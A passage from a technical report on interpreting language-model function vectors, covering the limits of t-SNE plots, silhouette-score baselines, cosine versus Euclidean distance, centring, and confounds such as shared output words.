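The gaps between clusters have a related problem. With $\sigma_i = 1$, a vector's weight is proportional to $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, at distance 1, about $10^{-8}$ at distance 6, and about $10^{-31}$ at distance 12. The last two are effectively zero, so the layout has almost no information about which of two remote tasks is twice as far away. At a common perplexity of 30, a vector with 49 others from its task close by can have nearly all of its weight within that task. The starting positions and the repulsion then largely determine which clusters end up side by side.

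### One picture for strong and weak clusters

A t-SNE plot does not show how well separated its clusters are. Suppose that vectors of the same task are 1 apart and vectors of different tasks are 2 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20, so a vector is now barely closer to vectors of its own task than to those of other tasks. But the addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-100/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The weights are therefore unchanged, and t-SNE can converge to exactly the same layouts as before.

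Such data are easy to construct. If every vector gets an extra component of length $\sqrt{50}$, at right angles to all the original vectors and to the other added components, the squared distance between any two vectors grows by 100. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough to do this for 900 vectors. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect, and the variation between prompts may partly behave like such noise.

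Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also made a weakly clustered copy of a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, and the two plots were hard to tell apart. In another experiment, they took 200 points that were all equally far from one another and found that changing the squared distances by about 1% could produce strikingly different plots. If the data are first reduced with PCA, as many researchers do, strong and weak clusters no longer give exactly the same plot, but clusters of very different strength could still give similar ones.

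The weak copy kept the order of the distances, so each point had the same nearest neighbours as before, and Hendel and colleagues' first claim still holds. Noise could produce clusters, but because t-SNE doesn't use the task labels, noise is very unlikely to produce 18 clusters that each hold the vectors of one task. The plot is good evidence that a vector's nearest neighbours come from its own task, but not of how much nearer they are than vectors from other tasks.

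t-SNE doesn't use the categories either, so categories that lined up in run after run from random starting positions would be some evidence of families. One layout with no count of neighbours is much weaker. If the layout had nothing to do with the categories, about 4 of the 18 tasks would still have their nearest neighbour in their own category. The proximity that Hendel and colleagues saw may well be real, but it remains a hypothesis that the distances between the 18 task averages could test.

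The same gap between levels appears in biology. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 23,800 cells from the mouse brain. t-SNE separated the cells into around a dozen families but did not show how the families group into larger classes. PCA showed the three main classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neuronal cells. In this comparison, tasks correspond to the families, and Hendel and colleagues' categories correspond to the classes.

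Adding a single point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. After they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, but PCA still showed them. In so many dimensions, the mean is the nearest neighbour of most of the points. A researcher who adds the average of all tasks to a plot as a reference point could accidentally cause the same problem.

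t-SNE also tends to hide outliers by drawing them among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. A badly extracted function vector could similarly appear inside a cluster where it doesn't belong.

### The case for careful use

De Bodt and colleagues know about these distortions but still defend the plots, which they compare to microscopes because both reveal things nobody thought to look for. They used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors. Both t-SNE and UMAP, a related method that pulls neighbours together more strongly, showed groups with recognisable topics. PCA showed a blur, and its two components captured 6.6% of the variance. Bergam and colleagues also concede that ignoring a constant added to all squared distances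 may help filter out noise.

De Bodt and colleagues defend using a plot to find a hypothesis, but advise against running a cluster analysis on its two-dimensional coordinates or basing definite scientific statements on it. Distances between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots don't indicate the distances in the data, they write, and they recommend reporting the share of nearest neighbours that the plot preserves. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly warns that insights from UMAP need experimental validation. Critics and defenders of these plots disagree about how useful they are, but agree that the distances between clusters are unreliable.

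Researchers do not always follow this advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to find them, in ways that may lead to bias. They also used linear projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, so the problem is not limited to nonlinear methods.

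### Tests in the full space

The silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues also use, measures how well a set of labels fits the distances. For vector $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other vectors with the same label, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the vectors of the nearest other label. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when a vector is much closer to its own group than to any other, near 0 when it is about as close to the nearest other group as to its own, and negative when another group is closer. Using only the nearest other group avoids the pooling problem in the histograms. A clustering's score is the average over all vectors.

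The four vectors from the previous section, $A=(10,0,3)$, $B=(10,0,-3)$, $C=(-10,1,0)$ and $D=(-10,-1,0)$, show why the computation belongs in the full space. Label $A$ and $B$ as one group and $C$ and $D$ as the other:

| | $a$ | $b$ | Full space | Two components | One component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6 | 20.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| C or D | 2 | 20.25 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |

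The columns for $a$ and $b$ give the distances in the full space. The groups are well separated there, but projecting onto one component raises the score from good to perfect because it discards all the distance within the groups.

Clusters can also look much cleaner in a plot than a fairly good score would suggest. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, examined a vision model that performs image tasks such as colouring and segmentation from an example. They ranked its attention heads by the ratio of variance between tasks to variance within tasks, and wrote that certain heads can cluster the data perfectly by task. The best head in their table had a silhouette score of 0.36, so a typical output was about 1.6 times as far from the outputs of the nearest other task as from those of its own. Two randomly chosen heads scored 0.07 and 0.04, and two low-ranked heads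 scored slightly below zero. The Davies–Bouldin score, which compares the spread of clusters with the distances between their centres and is better when lower, went from 1.3 for the best head to 21.8 for the worst. Readers can rank the heads by these scores, which is hard to do by looking at t-SNE plots.

#### Shuffled labels

To get a baseline for the score, the researcher shuffles the labels many times, computes the score each time and counts how often it is at least as high as with the true labels. If this rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the grouping.

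The researcher can test stability by shuffling the task labels over all 900 vectors, but a test for families must keep the 50 vectors of each task together and shuffle the category labels between whole tasks. Suppose that there are no families, and that vectors are 1 apart within a task and 2 apart between any two tasks. With Hendel and colleagues' category sizes, the silhouette score for the categories is still about 0.11, because each vector shares its category with 49 others from its own task. Shuffling single vectors would bring the score down to about zero, making the nonexistent families look highly significant. Shuffling whole tasks would give 0.11 every time, showing that the original score is not evidence of families. Computing the score on the 18 task averages also avoids the problem.

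The number of tasks limits what the test can show. Eighteen tasks can be divided into groups of 6, 4, 4 and 4 in more than 100 million ways. Six tasks can be divided into two families of three in only ten ways, so a perfect split would come up by chance one time in ten. Extracting more vectors per task doesn't help, since the claim is about tasks.

Shuffling also assumes that the researcher chose the categories before looking at the plot. Eighteen tasks contain 3,060 sets of four, and in most layouts some of these sets will form a neat group that somebody can name. A group found this way needs testing on new tasks.

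#### Resampling prompts and tasks

A real cluster should also appear in a different sample. The researcher can split each task's prompts into two halves, compute the task's average vector in each, and check whether the same tasks are nearest neighbours in both. Fresh prompts are better than resampling the old ones with replacement, because duplicates have a distance of zero from each other and make groups look tighter.

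Leaving out one task at a time shows whether a family depends on a single member. Adding new tasks is a stricter test. If translation tasks form a family, vectors for English to German should lie closer to the existing translation tasks than to the others, and the researcher can make this prediction before extracting them. A group that passes these tests is real in the sense that its members are closer to one another than to the rest, but they may be close for a reason other than a shared function, such as shared wording in the prompts.

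### Colours and categories

Colour makes a group easier to see whether or not the distances support it. Hendel and colleagues coloured their points by category, which gave six separate algorithmic clusters the same colour. Readers of such a plot tend to see these clusters as one region and overlook a cluster of another colour between them.

The categories are debatable. Changing "a" to "A" counts as algorithmic and changing "cat" to "cats" counts as linguistic, though both tasks alter the form of the input. Antonyms also count as linguistic, but they depend on meaning more than plurals do. Naming a person's native language counts as factual knowledge, yet its answers include languages used in the translation tasks. Another researcher could choose four different categories and might find groups that match them on the same plot.

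De Bodt and colleagues' Wikipedia figure shows how colours can make one plot look better than others. They found clusters on the two-dimensional UMAP plot and used them to colour the plots from all six methods they compared, so the colours look tidiest on the UMAP plot. They say in the caption that these clusters are only annotation and are unsuitable for further analysis, but a reader who skips it may take the tidy colours as proof that UMAP did best.

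Colouring the points by recorded properties other than category can expose differences between batches of data. For function vectors, these properties could include the prompt format, the number of examples and the length of the answer. It also helps to look at the points in grey first and mark any groups before colouring them by category.

### Groups that the plot does not show

Sometimes a plot shows no groups even though the vectors do carry the distinction. Earlier proofs guarantee that t-SNE shows sufficiently well-separated clusters, but Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* that real data often violate the proofs' assumptions. In several data sets, t-SNE hid clusters despite strong signals. Better optimisation did not solve the problem, because a layout that scores better on t-SNE's objective can show the clusters less clearly.

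*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) compares t-SNE with a classifier, a small neural network trained to predict a property of a sentence from its language model vector. The classifier predicted complexity, as rated by human readers, consistently better than a baseline that used only word counts, while t-SNE plots of such vectors showed no separate groups. One plot had two visible clusters, but they did not match the two classes.

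The classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising length, since the complex English sentences averaged 25 words and the simple ones 14. The ambiguity results show why it should be compared with a word-count baseline. Its accuracy was above 50% there too, but word counts did about as well, and in one case they reached 66% against the classifier's 58%.

A classifier can separate two classes almost perfectly even when their silhouette score is close to zero. For example, two classes of vectors with 768 entries might have means 6 apart in one direction, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every entry. The best dividing plane classifies 99.9% of these vectors correctly. But the typical distance is 39.2 within a class and 39.6 between classes, so the silhouette score is only about 0.01. The random variation in squared distances is larger than the contribution of the class difference,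 so many vectors have their nearest neighbours in the wrong class. A t-SNE plot would therefore probably not separate the classes, but a PCA plot would, given enough vectors, because the variance along the line between the class means is ten times that in any perpendicular direction.

These classes barely cluster in the full space but form clear clusters along that single direction, so any claim about a cluster has to specify the space. Scattered translation tasks might likewise share a direction that the other tasks lack.

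Classifiers can also mislead when there are few tasks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 900 vectors in general position under any labels, including random ones, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence of a real cluster. To support a claim about task families, the researcher has to train the classifier on some tasks and test it on others, because testing on new prompts for the same tasks only shows whether the vectors are stable.

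Bhattacharya and colleagues also showed how selection can create clusters. They started with ambiguous and unambiguous sentences that formed no groups on a t-SNE plot. They picked the two most distant vectors from opposite classes, then kept the vectors in each class that were closest to the one picked from that class or furthest from the one picked from the other. This removed half of the data, and t-SNE then showed clusters by class, which would not have happened if they had removed a random half. A study that drops vectors before plotting should therefore state its rule for choosing them, and a rule that uses distances between the vectors deserves particular suspicion.

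### Clusters that form layer by layer

Whether task clusters appear can also depend on the layer and on how the prompt is written. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studied small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt gave six-dimensional inputs and the matching outputs of a hidden linear function, and the model had to predict the next output. In a three-layer model, a PCA plot of the hidden states for three such functions showed clusters only from the output of the second layer onward, and these clusters still overlapped considerably.

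The choice of tasks also helped the plot show separate clusters. The training functions came from six overlapping groups in a continuous space, and the three plotted functions are the centres of three of these groups. The centres are 1.4 apart, while two functions drawn from the same group are typically about 1.7 apart. A plot of randomly drawn functions would probably have shown a more continuous cloud.

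Prompt format made a larger difference. The clusters appeared when inputs and outputs simply alternated after an initial marker, and the task information was then at the output tokens. With a separator between each input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the states at the separator were nearly identical for all three functions. The researchers suggest that a large pretrained model has learned from its training text what a separator such as an arrow means and uses it to collect information about the task, whereas nothing in the small models' training leads them to do this.

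In deeper models, the task information was spread over several layers, and no single layer held a clear task vector. An eight-layer model could still learn the functions from examples, but a vector taken from one of its layers carried almost no usable information about the task. A plot of one layer or one token may therefore show no task clusters even when the model performs the tasks well.

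## What the distance between two function vectors measures

Nearest neighbours, silhouette scores and PCA all depend on a distance, and this report has so far used straight-line distance. Many papers on language models instead use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which can identify different tasks as closest. Interpreting either measure requires a baseline, because a distance of 12 or a cosine of 0.9 may be large for one set of vectors and small for another.

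### Two measures, two rankings

For two function vectors $u$ and $v$, the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity are

$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - v_k)^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. If all the vectors have length one, the distance equals $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))}$, and both measures rank pairs in the same order of similarity. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) gives this formula and notes that neither measure can always replace the other.

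*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example with three invented text vectors, $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.8,0.6)$ and $C=(0,1)$. The cosine of $A$ with $B$ is 0.8 and with $C$ it is 0, so $B$ is the better match. Multiplying $B$ by five leaves its cosine with $A$ at 0.8 but moves it to $(4,3)$, which is 4.24 from $A$. $C$ is only 1.41 from $A$, so it is now the better match by Euclidean distance.

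Whether the distance between function vectors should reflect their lengths depends on how the researcher uses the vectors. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the hidden state without rescaling it, so a longer vector changes the state more. Wang and colleagues multiply each vector by a range of factors, from 1 to 25 in Gemma-2-2B, and keep the best accuracy, so a moderate difference in length hardly matters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales its vector to length one and then sets the strength in proportion to the length of the hidden state, so the vector's original length has no effect.

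A single study can use the same vector in both ways. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a well-known vector for a model's refusal of requests. The researchers who found it added it to activations at its original length in one experiment. In another, they removed its direction from the activations, so its length didn't matter. Both experiments are valid, but a vector with the same direction and twice the length would be equivalent to the original only in the experiment that removed the direction.

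### Baselines

Euclidean distances between function vectors have no fixed scale. If a model's vectors were all twice as long, every distance would double and the map would keep its shape. This makes distances from different layers hard to compare, since hidden states typically grow longer with depth, as Adler and colleagues note. Distances from different models are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues sum the outputs of 20 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 70 in Gemma-2-27B, and a sum of more outputs will usually be longer.

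The most useful baseline is the distance between repeated extractions of the same task. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared distance of single-prompt vectors from their task's true average, and suppose that it is the same for two tasks with true averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$. If the researcher estimates each average from $n$ independent prompts, the expected squared distance between the estimates is

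$$\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For two extractions of one task, only the second term remains. With $\sigma = 20$ and 100 prompts, repeated averages of one task are typically 2.8 apart. Two tasks whose estimated averages are 3 apart are barely distinguishable, because subtracting the noise term from the squared distance leaves about 1. Two tasks with averages 12 apart clearly differ, even though two single prompts of the same task are typically 28 apart. The same-task baseline must therefore use the same kind of vector as the distance being judged, either averages or single prompts.

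A researcher with only 100 prompts per task can split them into two halves and measure the distance between the halves' average vectors. Averages over 50 prompts are noisier than averages over all 100, so the researcher has to divide this distance by $\sqrt 2$ to get the baseline for full averages. This baseline accounts only for variation due to the choice of examples. If every prompt has the same template, it doesn't show how far the vector would move with a different template.

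The typical distance between pairs of tasks gives a second reference point. Suppose antonyms and synonyms are 12 apart, and repeated extractions of the same task are 3 apart. If typical pairs of tasks are 40 apart, antonyms and synonyms are distinct but unusually close. If typical pairs are 13 apart, the distance between antonyms and synonyms is ordinary.

Zero is a poor baseline for the cosine between two function vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so almost any two vectors from a language model will look very similar by comparison. Function vectors come from the same heads, usually at the same kind of token, so they can have a lot in common regardless of their tasks.

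### A component that all tasks share

The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share a large first component. Subtracting their mean, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a cosine of −1. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is still 2 after the subtraction.

More generally, write two task vectors as $u=c+a$ and $v=c+b$, where $c$ is common to all tasks and $a$ and $b$ are specific to one. If $c$ has length $R$, and $a$ and $b$ have length $r$ and are at right angles to $c$, then

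$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{R^2 + r^2\cos(a,b)}{R^2+r^2}.$$

If the common part $c$ is three times as long as the specific parts, two tasks with unrelated (orthogonal) specific parts still have a cosine of 0.9. The common part doesn't affect the distance, because $c$ cancels in $u-v$.

PCA subtracts the mean, so a table of raw cosines can seem to contradict a PCA plot of the same vectors. For example, if $(20,2)$ is added to the pair above, it points in exactly the same direction as $(10,1)$, while $(10,-1)$ points in a slightly different direction. But on the plot, which is exact for vectors with two entries, $(10,1)$ is 2 from $(10,-1)$ and about 10 from $(20,2)$. Both results are correct, because raw cosines compare directions from the zero vector and the plot shows distances between the vectors. The cosines that correspond to a PCA plot are those of the centred vectors, which appear as angles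 at the plot's origin if the plot keeps most of both vectors.

Subtracting the mean of two different vectors always leaves them with a cosine of −1, so the −1 above isn't evidence that the tasks are opposites. If $n$ tasks are all equally far from one another, every centred cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.2 for six tasks and −0.06 for 18. This value, rather than zero, is the baseline for tasks with no special relation.

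The centred cosine also depends on the other tasks in the set. Among the four vectors used earlier, $A=(10,0,3)$ and $B=(10,0,-3)$ have a centred cosine of 0.83 because $C$ and $D$ bring the mean to the origin. Without $C$ and $D$, the centred cosine is −1. The distance between $A$ and $B$ is 6 in both cases. A collection with a dozen translation tasks would likewise have a mean near the translation vectors. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* partly avoids this by subtracting the mean of the class means. A class with more prompts then has no more weight than the others, but a family with more classes still has more weight.

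### Subtracting an average before injection

The shared component matters in practice for steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change the content or style of a model's output. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts this component by averaging the activations for texts with the desired property, then subtracting the average for a broad sample of text. The centred vector steered models better than the uncentred average. In GPT-J, however, centring helped at the best layer but not at every layer. The benefit seems to be largest in models whose activations are most strongly offset in one direction, but changes in the offset from layer to layer did not appear to predict where centring would help.

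*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applies the same subtraction to function vectors. It attributes the benefit to removing an offset that encodes no task-specific information and dilutes the vector. The first claim is plausible if it means that the offset doesn't help tell tasks apart, since all the tasks share it. Whether the offset affects the model after injection has to be tested separately.

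Subtracting the heads' predicted output from their actual output had mixed results in Adler and colleagues' experiments from September 2026. In Gemma-2-2B, with heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' causal measure, vectors built from these deviations gave higher accuracy than the plain sums on five of six tasks and tied on the sixth. On the past tense, for example, accuracy rose from 47% to 87%. With heads chosen by the size of the deviation, subtraction helped on no task and lowered accuracy on four, mostly by about three points, which is within the sampling error.

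In GPT-2 small, the deviation for capitals always produced the name of a capital, but the plain average never did. The subtraction can greatly change the raw cosines between tasks even when it leaves the distances between them unchanged. A high raw cosine between plain averages may therefore reflect a component that hinders injection.

### Cosines of 0.75 to 0.98

Wang and colleagues compared two average function vectors for the same task. In one, the content that the heads collected from each example could include information from earlier examples. In the other, the model processed each example separately. They kept the heads' attention the same in both, so only the content differed. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from roughly 0.75 to 0.98 across models, tasks and numbers of examples, and how to interpret them depends on the choice of baseline. Wang and colleagues conclude that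 interaction between examples refines the task vector within its existing subspace without turning it into a qualitatively different representation.

The figures rule out that the two vectors are opposite or at right angles, but they don't show that what the vectors share is specific to the task. By the formula above, two vectors with unrelated specific parts have a cosine of 0.75 if the common part is 1.7 times as long as those parts, and 0.98 if it is 7 times as long. The whole reported range could therefore come from a component that every task has. Ruling this out requires the cosines between different tasks. A cosine of 0.9 between two versions of capitals would be strong evidence that they share something specific to the task if different tasks, such as capitals and past tense, had a cosine of 0.3, but not if they also had a cosine of 0.9.

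Wang and colleagues also rebuilt whole-prompt vectors from the vectors for single examples. When they used examples from the wrong prompts, the average cosine with the real vector was still often 0.80–0.85, compared with at least 0.925 for examples from the right prompts. It fell to nearly zero when they randomly rearranged the vectors' entries. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore far above what random directions would give, but common for mismatched prompts. These values aren't directly comparable with the range of 0.75 to 0.98, because they come from single prompts and from sums with fitted weights.

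With three examples in the prompt, the cosines were typically above 0.9 on ordinary tasks, and they fell systematically with five and ten. This trend is easier to interpret than the range as a whole because the task and method stay constant. It supports the claim that interaction changes the vector more in longer prompts, although a change in the size of the shared component could also contribute.

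Two vectors can also be a sizeable distance apart when their cosine is close to 1. If they have equal length, the distance between them is 0.2 times that length at a cosine of 0.98, and 0.71 times at a cosine of 0.75. If the vectors for different tasks on a map are only a tenth of their length apart, a change that leaves a vector's length the same but gives it a cosine of 0.98 with the original is twice as large as the difference between tasks.

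### A few dominant entries

The shared component may be concentrated in a few entries. Adler and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a few dimensions of transformer states dominate similarity measures but contribute little to the model's behaviour. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who studied "massive activations", very large entries that stay nearly the same whatever the context. Because of these findings and the general offset, Adler and colleagues centre the data before computing any of the measures they use to judge their predictions.

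Suppose two states have 4,096 entries each. One entry is 200 in both, and the others are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cosine between the states is about 0.91, almost entirely because of the shared entry. If that entry is 200 in every state, centring removes it. The distance between the two states is about 90 with or without centring, because the entry is the same in both and adds nothing to their difference.

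But a dominant entry that varies can distort distances too. If it is 200 in one state and 300 in the other, it adds 10,000 to a squared distance of about 8,190, more than all the other entries together. It would probably also dominate the first principal component. Centring doesn't remove this variation. A researcher can check for the problem by computing each entry's share of the squared distance, then leaving out the few with the largest shares and seeing whether the nearest neighbours change. If they do, the researcher can then test whether those entries affect the output, because a large entry may be relevant.

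A function vector contains only what the selected heads write, so it may lack the dominant entries of the state, which averaged-state vectors always include. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given model that turns texts into vectors.

### Which distance the model itself uses

Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight, but the later layers of a model may respond strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all to a change in another. A measure that reflected the model's computation would weight each direction by how strongly the later layers respond to it, though the model's outputs don't always determine these weights.

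*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows how this can happen with learned embeddings, vectors that represent items such as products. The cosines between embeddings can be arbitrary even when training determines the dot products uniquely, because the embeddings can be rescaled without changing those dot products. Suppose that a model scores a user's interest in an item by the dot product of their vectors, and two items are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 leaves all the scores unchanged, but the items are now $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Euclidean distance has the same problem, since rescaling the second entry instead would triple the distance between the items.

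The last step of a language model has the same freedom. The model scores each possible next token $y$ by the dot product of a final state $\lambda$ and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Park and colleagues use this in their "causal inner product". For any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\bar\gamma_0$, replace the two vectors by

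$$\ell = A^{-\top}\lambda, \qquad g(y) = A(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma_0).$$

Then $\ell^\top g(y) = \lambda^\top\gamma(y) - \lambda^\top\bar\gamma_0$. The last term is the same for every token, so the probabilities do not change. But the distance between two final states becomes $\|A^{-\top}(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\|$, which can change which pairs are closer. For example, suppose the states in one pair differ by $(2,0)$ and those in another differ by $(0,3)$. The first pair is closer, but halving the second coordinate reduces the second pair's distance from 3 to 1.5, making that pair closer.

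The probabilities are the same for every $A$, so choosing one requires another criterion. Park and colleagues choose $A$ so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes the result as a single geometry for reading concepts from a model and for steering it. This is a good reason to prefer their inner product for final states and output words. It is a weaker reason to use it for function vectors, because researchers usually inject those about a third of the way through a model, before many nonlinear layers.

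#### The same freedom in the middle layers

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a model shouldn't depend on changes to its weights that leave its behaviour the same. Inside an attention head, such changes can rescale the queries and keys almost arbitrarily, so the distance between two queries or two keys isn't a property of the model's function. But these changes don't alter the running hidden state, so they don't rule out claims about angles there. Heads write their outputs into this state, so the objection doesn't apply to function vectors.

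Before each attention and feed-forward block, Llama and Gemma models divide the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which equals its Euclidean length up to a constant factor. Stretching some directions of the state more than others would change this length, so it isn't a harmless relabelling here, unlike for the items and users. Rotating the whole space would preserve this length and all distances and cosines. Euclidean distance still isn't the model's measure of similarity between tasks, because the weights applied after this division amplify some directions and suppress others.

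The table shows how the three measures respond when all the vectors in a set undergo the same kind of change.

| Change to the vectors | Euclidean distance | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant vector to all | same | changes | same |
| Rotate the whole space | same | same | same |
| Multiply all by one positive number | same ranking | same | same |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | changes | same | changes |
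| Stretch some directions more than others | changes | changes | changes |

### Ordinary distance as a default

Euclidean distance is a workable default for a PCA map because PCA already relies on it. As Yao and colleagues point out, PCA needs an inner product to order directions by explained variance. The lower bound and the discarded distance hold only for the Euclidean inner product, so a researcher who prefers another one needs to transform the vectors before running PCA. Euclidean distance also doesn't depend on the shared component, as the raw cosine does, or on which other tasks are in the set, as the centred cosine does.

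Distance measures that adapt to the data need more data than most maps are based on. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread in each direction, places the four vectors $A$ to $D$ all the same distance apart. It does the same to any 18 task averages that span 17 dimensions, which removes the structure that the map is supposed to show. Estimating the spread within tasks from 900 single-prompt vectors avoids this, but the estimate covers at most 882 of 4,096 dimensions and requires an assumption about the rest.

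The default can still mislead when vectors differ greatly in length or a few entries dominate, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with centred cosines and without the largest entries. The measures can disagree about two tasks near the mean of the set, which are close together by distance but have short centred vectors that may point in any direction. The small distance is real, but the centred cosine may be mostly extraction noise, which the split into halves would reveal. Establishing that the model behaves similarly on two nearby tasks requires testing its outputs, since none of these measures can show it.

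## What else can put functions in the same cluster

Suppose the vectors for two tasks, naming a landmark's country and naming a national park's country, are close in the full space and stay close when the researcher extracts them again from new prompts. The model may group the two functions because they are alike. But the vectors could also be close because both tasks have country names as answers, or because the researcher extracted both from the same template, in the same language and at the same token, as researchers normally do.

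| Shared property | Two tasks it could bring together | Same task with the property changed |
|---|---|---|
| Output words | country of a landmark, country of a park | sentiment labelled "positive/negative", then "favourable/unfavourable" |
| Type of input | capital of a country, currency of a country | antonyms of adjectives, then of nouns |
| Prompt format | antonyms and plurals, both as multiple choice | antonyms as open questions, then as multiple choice |
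| Language | antonyms in French, English-to-French translation | antonyms in English, then in French |
| Last token | two tasks whose prompts end in an arrow | prompts ending in an arrow, then in a colon |
| Position of reading | two tasks read at the start of a question | the same prompts read just before the answer |

### Shared output words

To look for output words in their function vectors, Todd and colleagues passed each vector through the last step of GPT-J, which scores the possible next tokens, and listed the most probable ones. The landmark–country vector gave Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The park–country vector gave Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Italy and Mexico, so four of the top five tokens were the same. Most other vectors also decoded to possible answers, such as past-tense verbs for the past-tense task and "positive" and "negative" for sentiment.

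Translation was an exception. The vectors for English to French, German and Spanish decoded to nonsense, but they shared three of their top five tokens. If these vectors form a cluster, it is hard to attribute the cluster to shared output words, because the three languages have mostly different words and none of those words appeared among the top tokens.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words are enough to make a vector work. They kept only the 100 most probable tokens of each distribution, searched for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities, and injected it into prompts without examples. They also repeated the search with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

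| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country–capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present–past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular–plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

With the top 100 tokens, accuracy on four of the six tasks fell to about 5%, roughly GPT-J's average with no vector. Capitals did much better, perhaps because the query already names the country and the vector only has to make the model more likely to output capital cities. For most tasks, the leading output words are part of the vector but not enough to make it work.

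The results for the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret. A function vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so 50,000 probabilities should be enough to determine its direction almost completely, including any parts unrelated to the answers. A vector that matches all of them is therefore close to a copy of the original, though its length may differ because GPT-J normalises the state before scoring the tokens. So the 39.6% for antonyms doesn't show that the antonym vector consists mostly of output words.

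The test also doesn't show what causes a cluster, because it measures what makes a vector work, and a component that contributes little to accuracy can still account for most of the distance between two vectors. A more direct check is to remove the part of each vector that lies in the directions of the output words and recompute the distances. If the landmark and park vectors are still unusually close, the country names don't fully explain why they cluster.

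Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) apply a projection of this kind to individual attention heads in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention*. They measure how much of a head's output lies in the space spanned by the vectors the model uses to score the possible answers. Heads that rank high on this measure help the model recognise which answers are possible. The researchers use a separate measure to find heads that favour the correct answer over the others. They argue that the recognition heads explain why vectors built from head outputs work when injected.

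A function vector may mainly represent the set of possible answers. If so, sentiment classification and the same task with its two labels swapped would have almost the same vector, even though their correct answers are always opposite. This pair would be a good test for any plot that includes classification tasks.

The output words are less visible in other kinds of vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted the mean hidden state for prompts without demonstrations from the mean for prompts with them. When these vectors were decoded for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the 50 most probable tokens included almost no correct answers (0.3–3.5% on average), even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. The past-tense vectors decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Shared vocabulary is therefore a more likely explanation for clusters of Todd and colleagues'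 vectors than for clusters of these difference vectors, although decoding can miss information about the answers that later layers would bring out.

### Shared inputs

Output type seems a more likely cause of a cluster than input type, because Todd and colleagues found that the heads they selected attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Input type could still matter, since the hidden state at an answer also contains information about the input before it.

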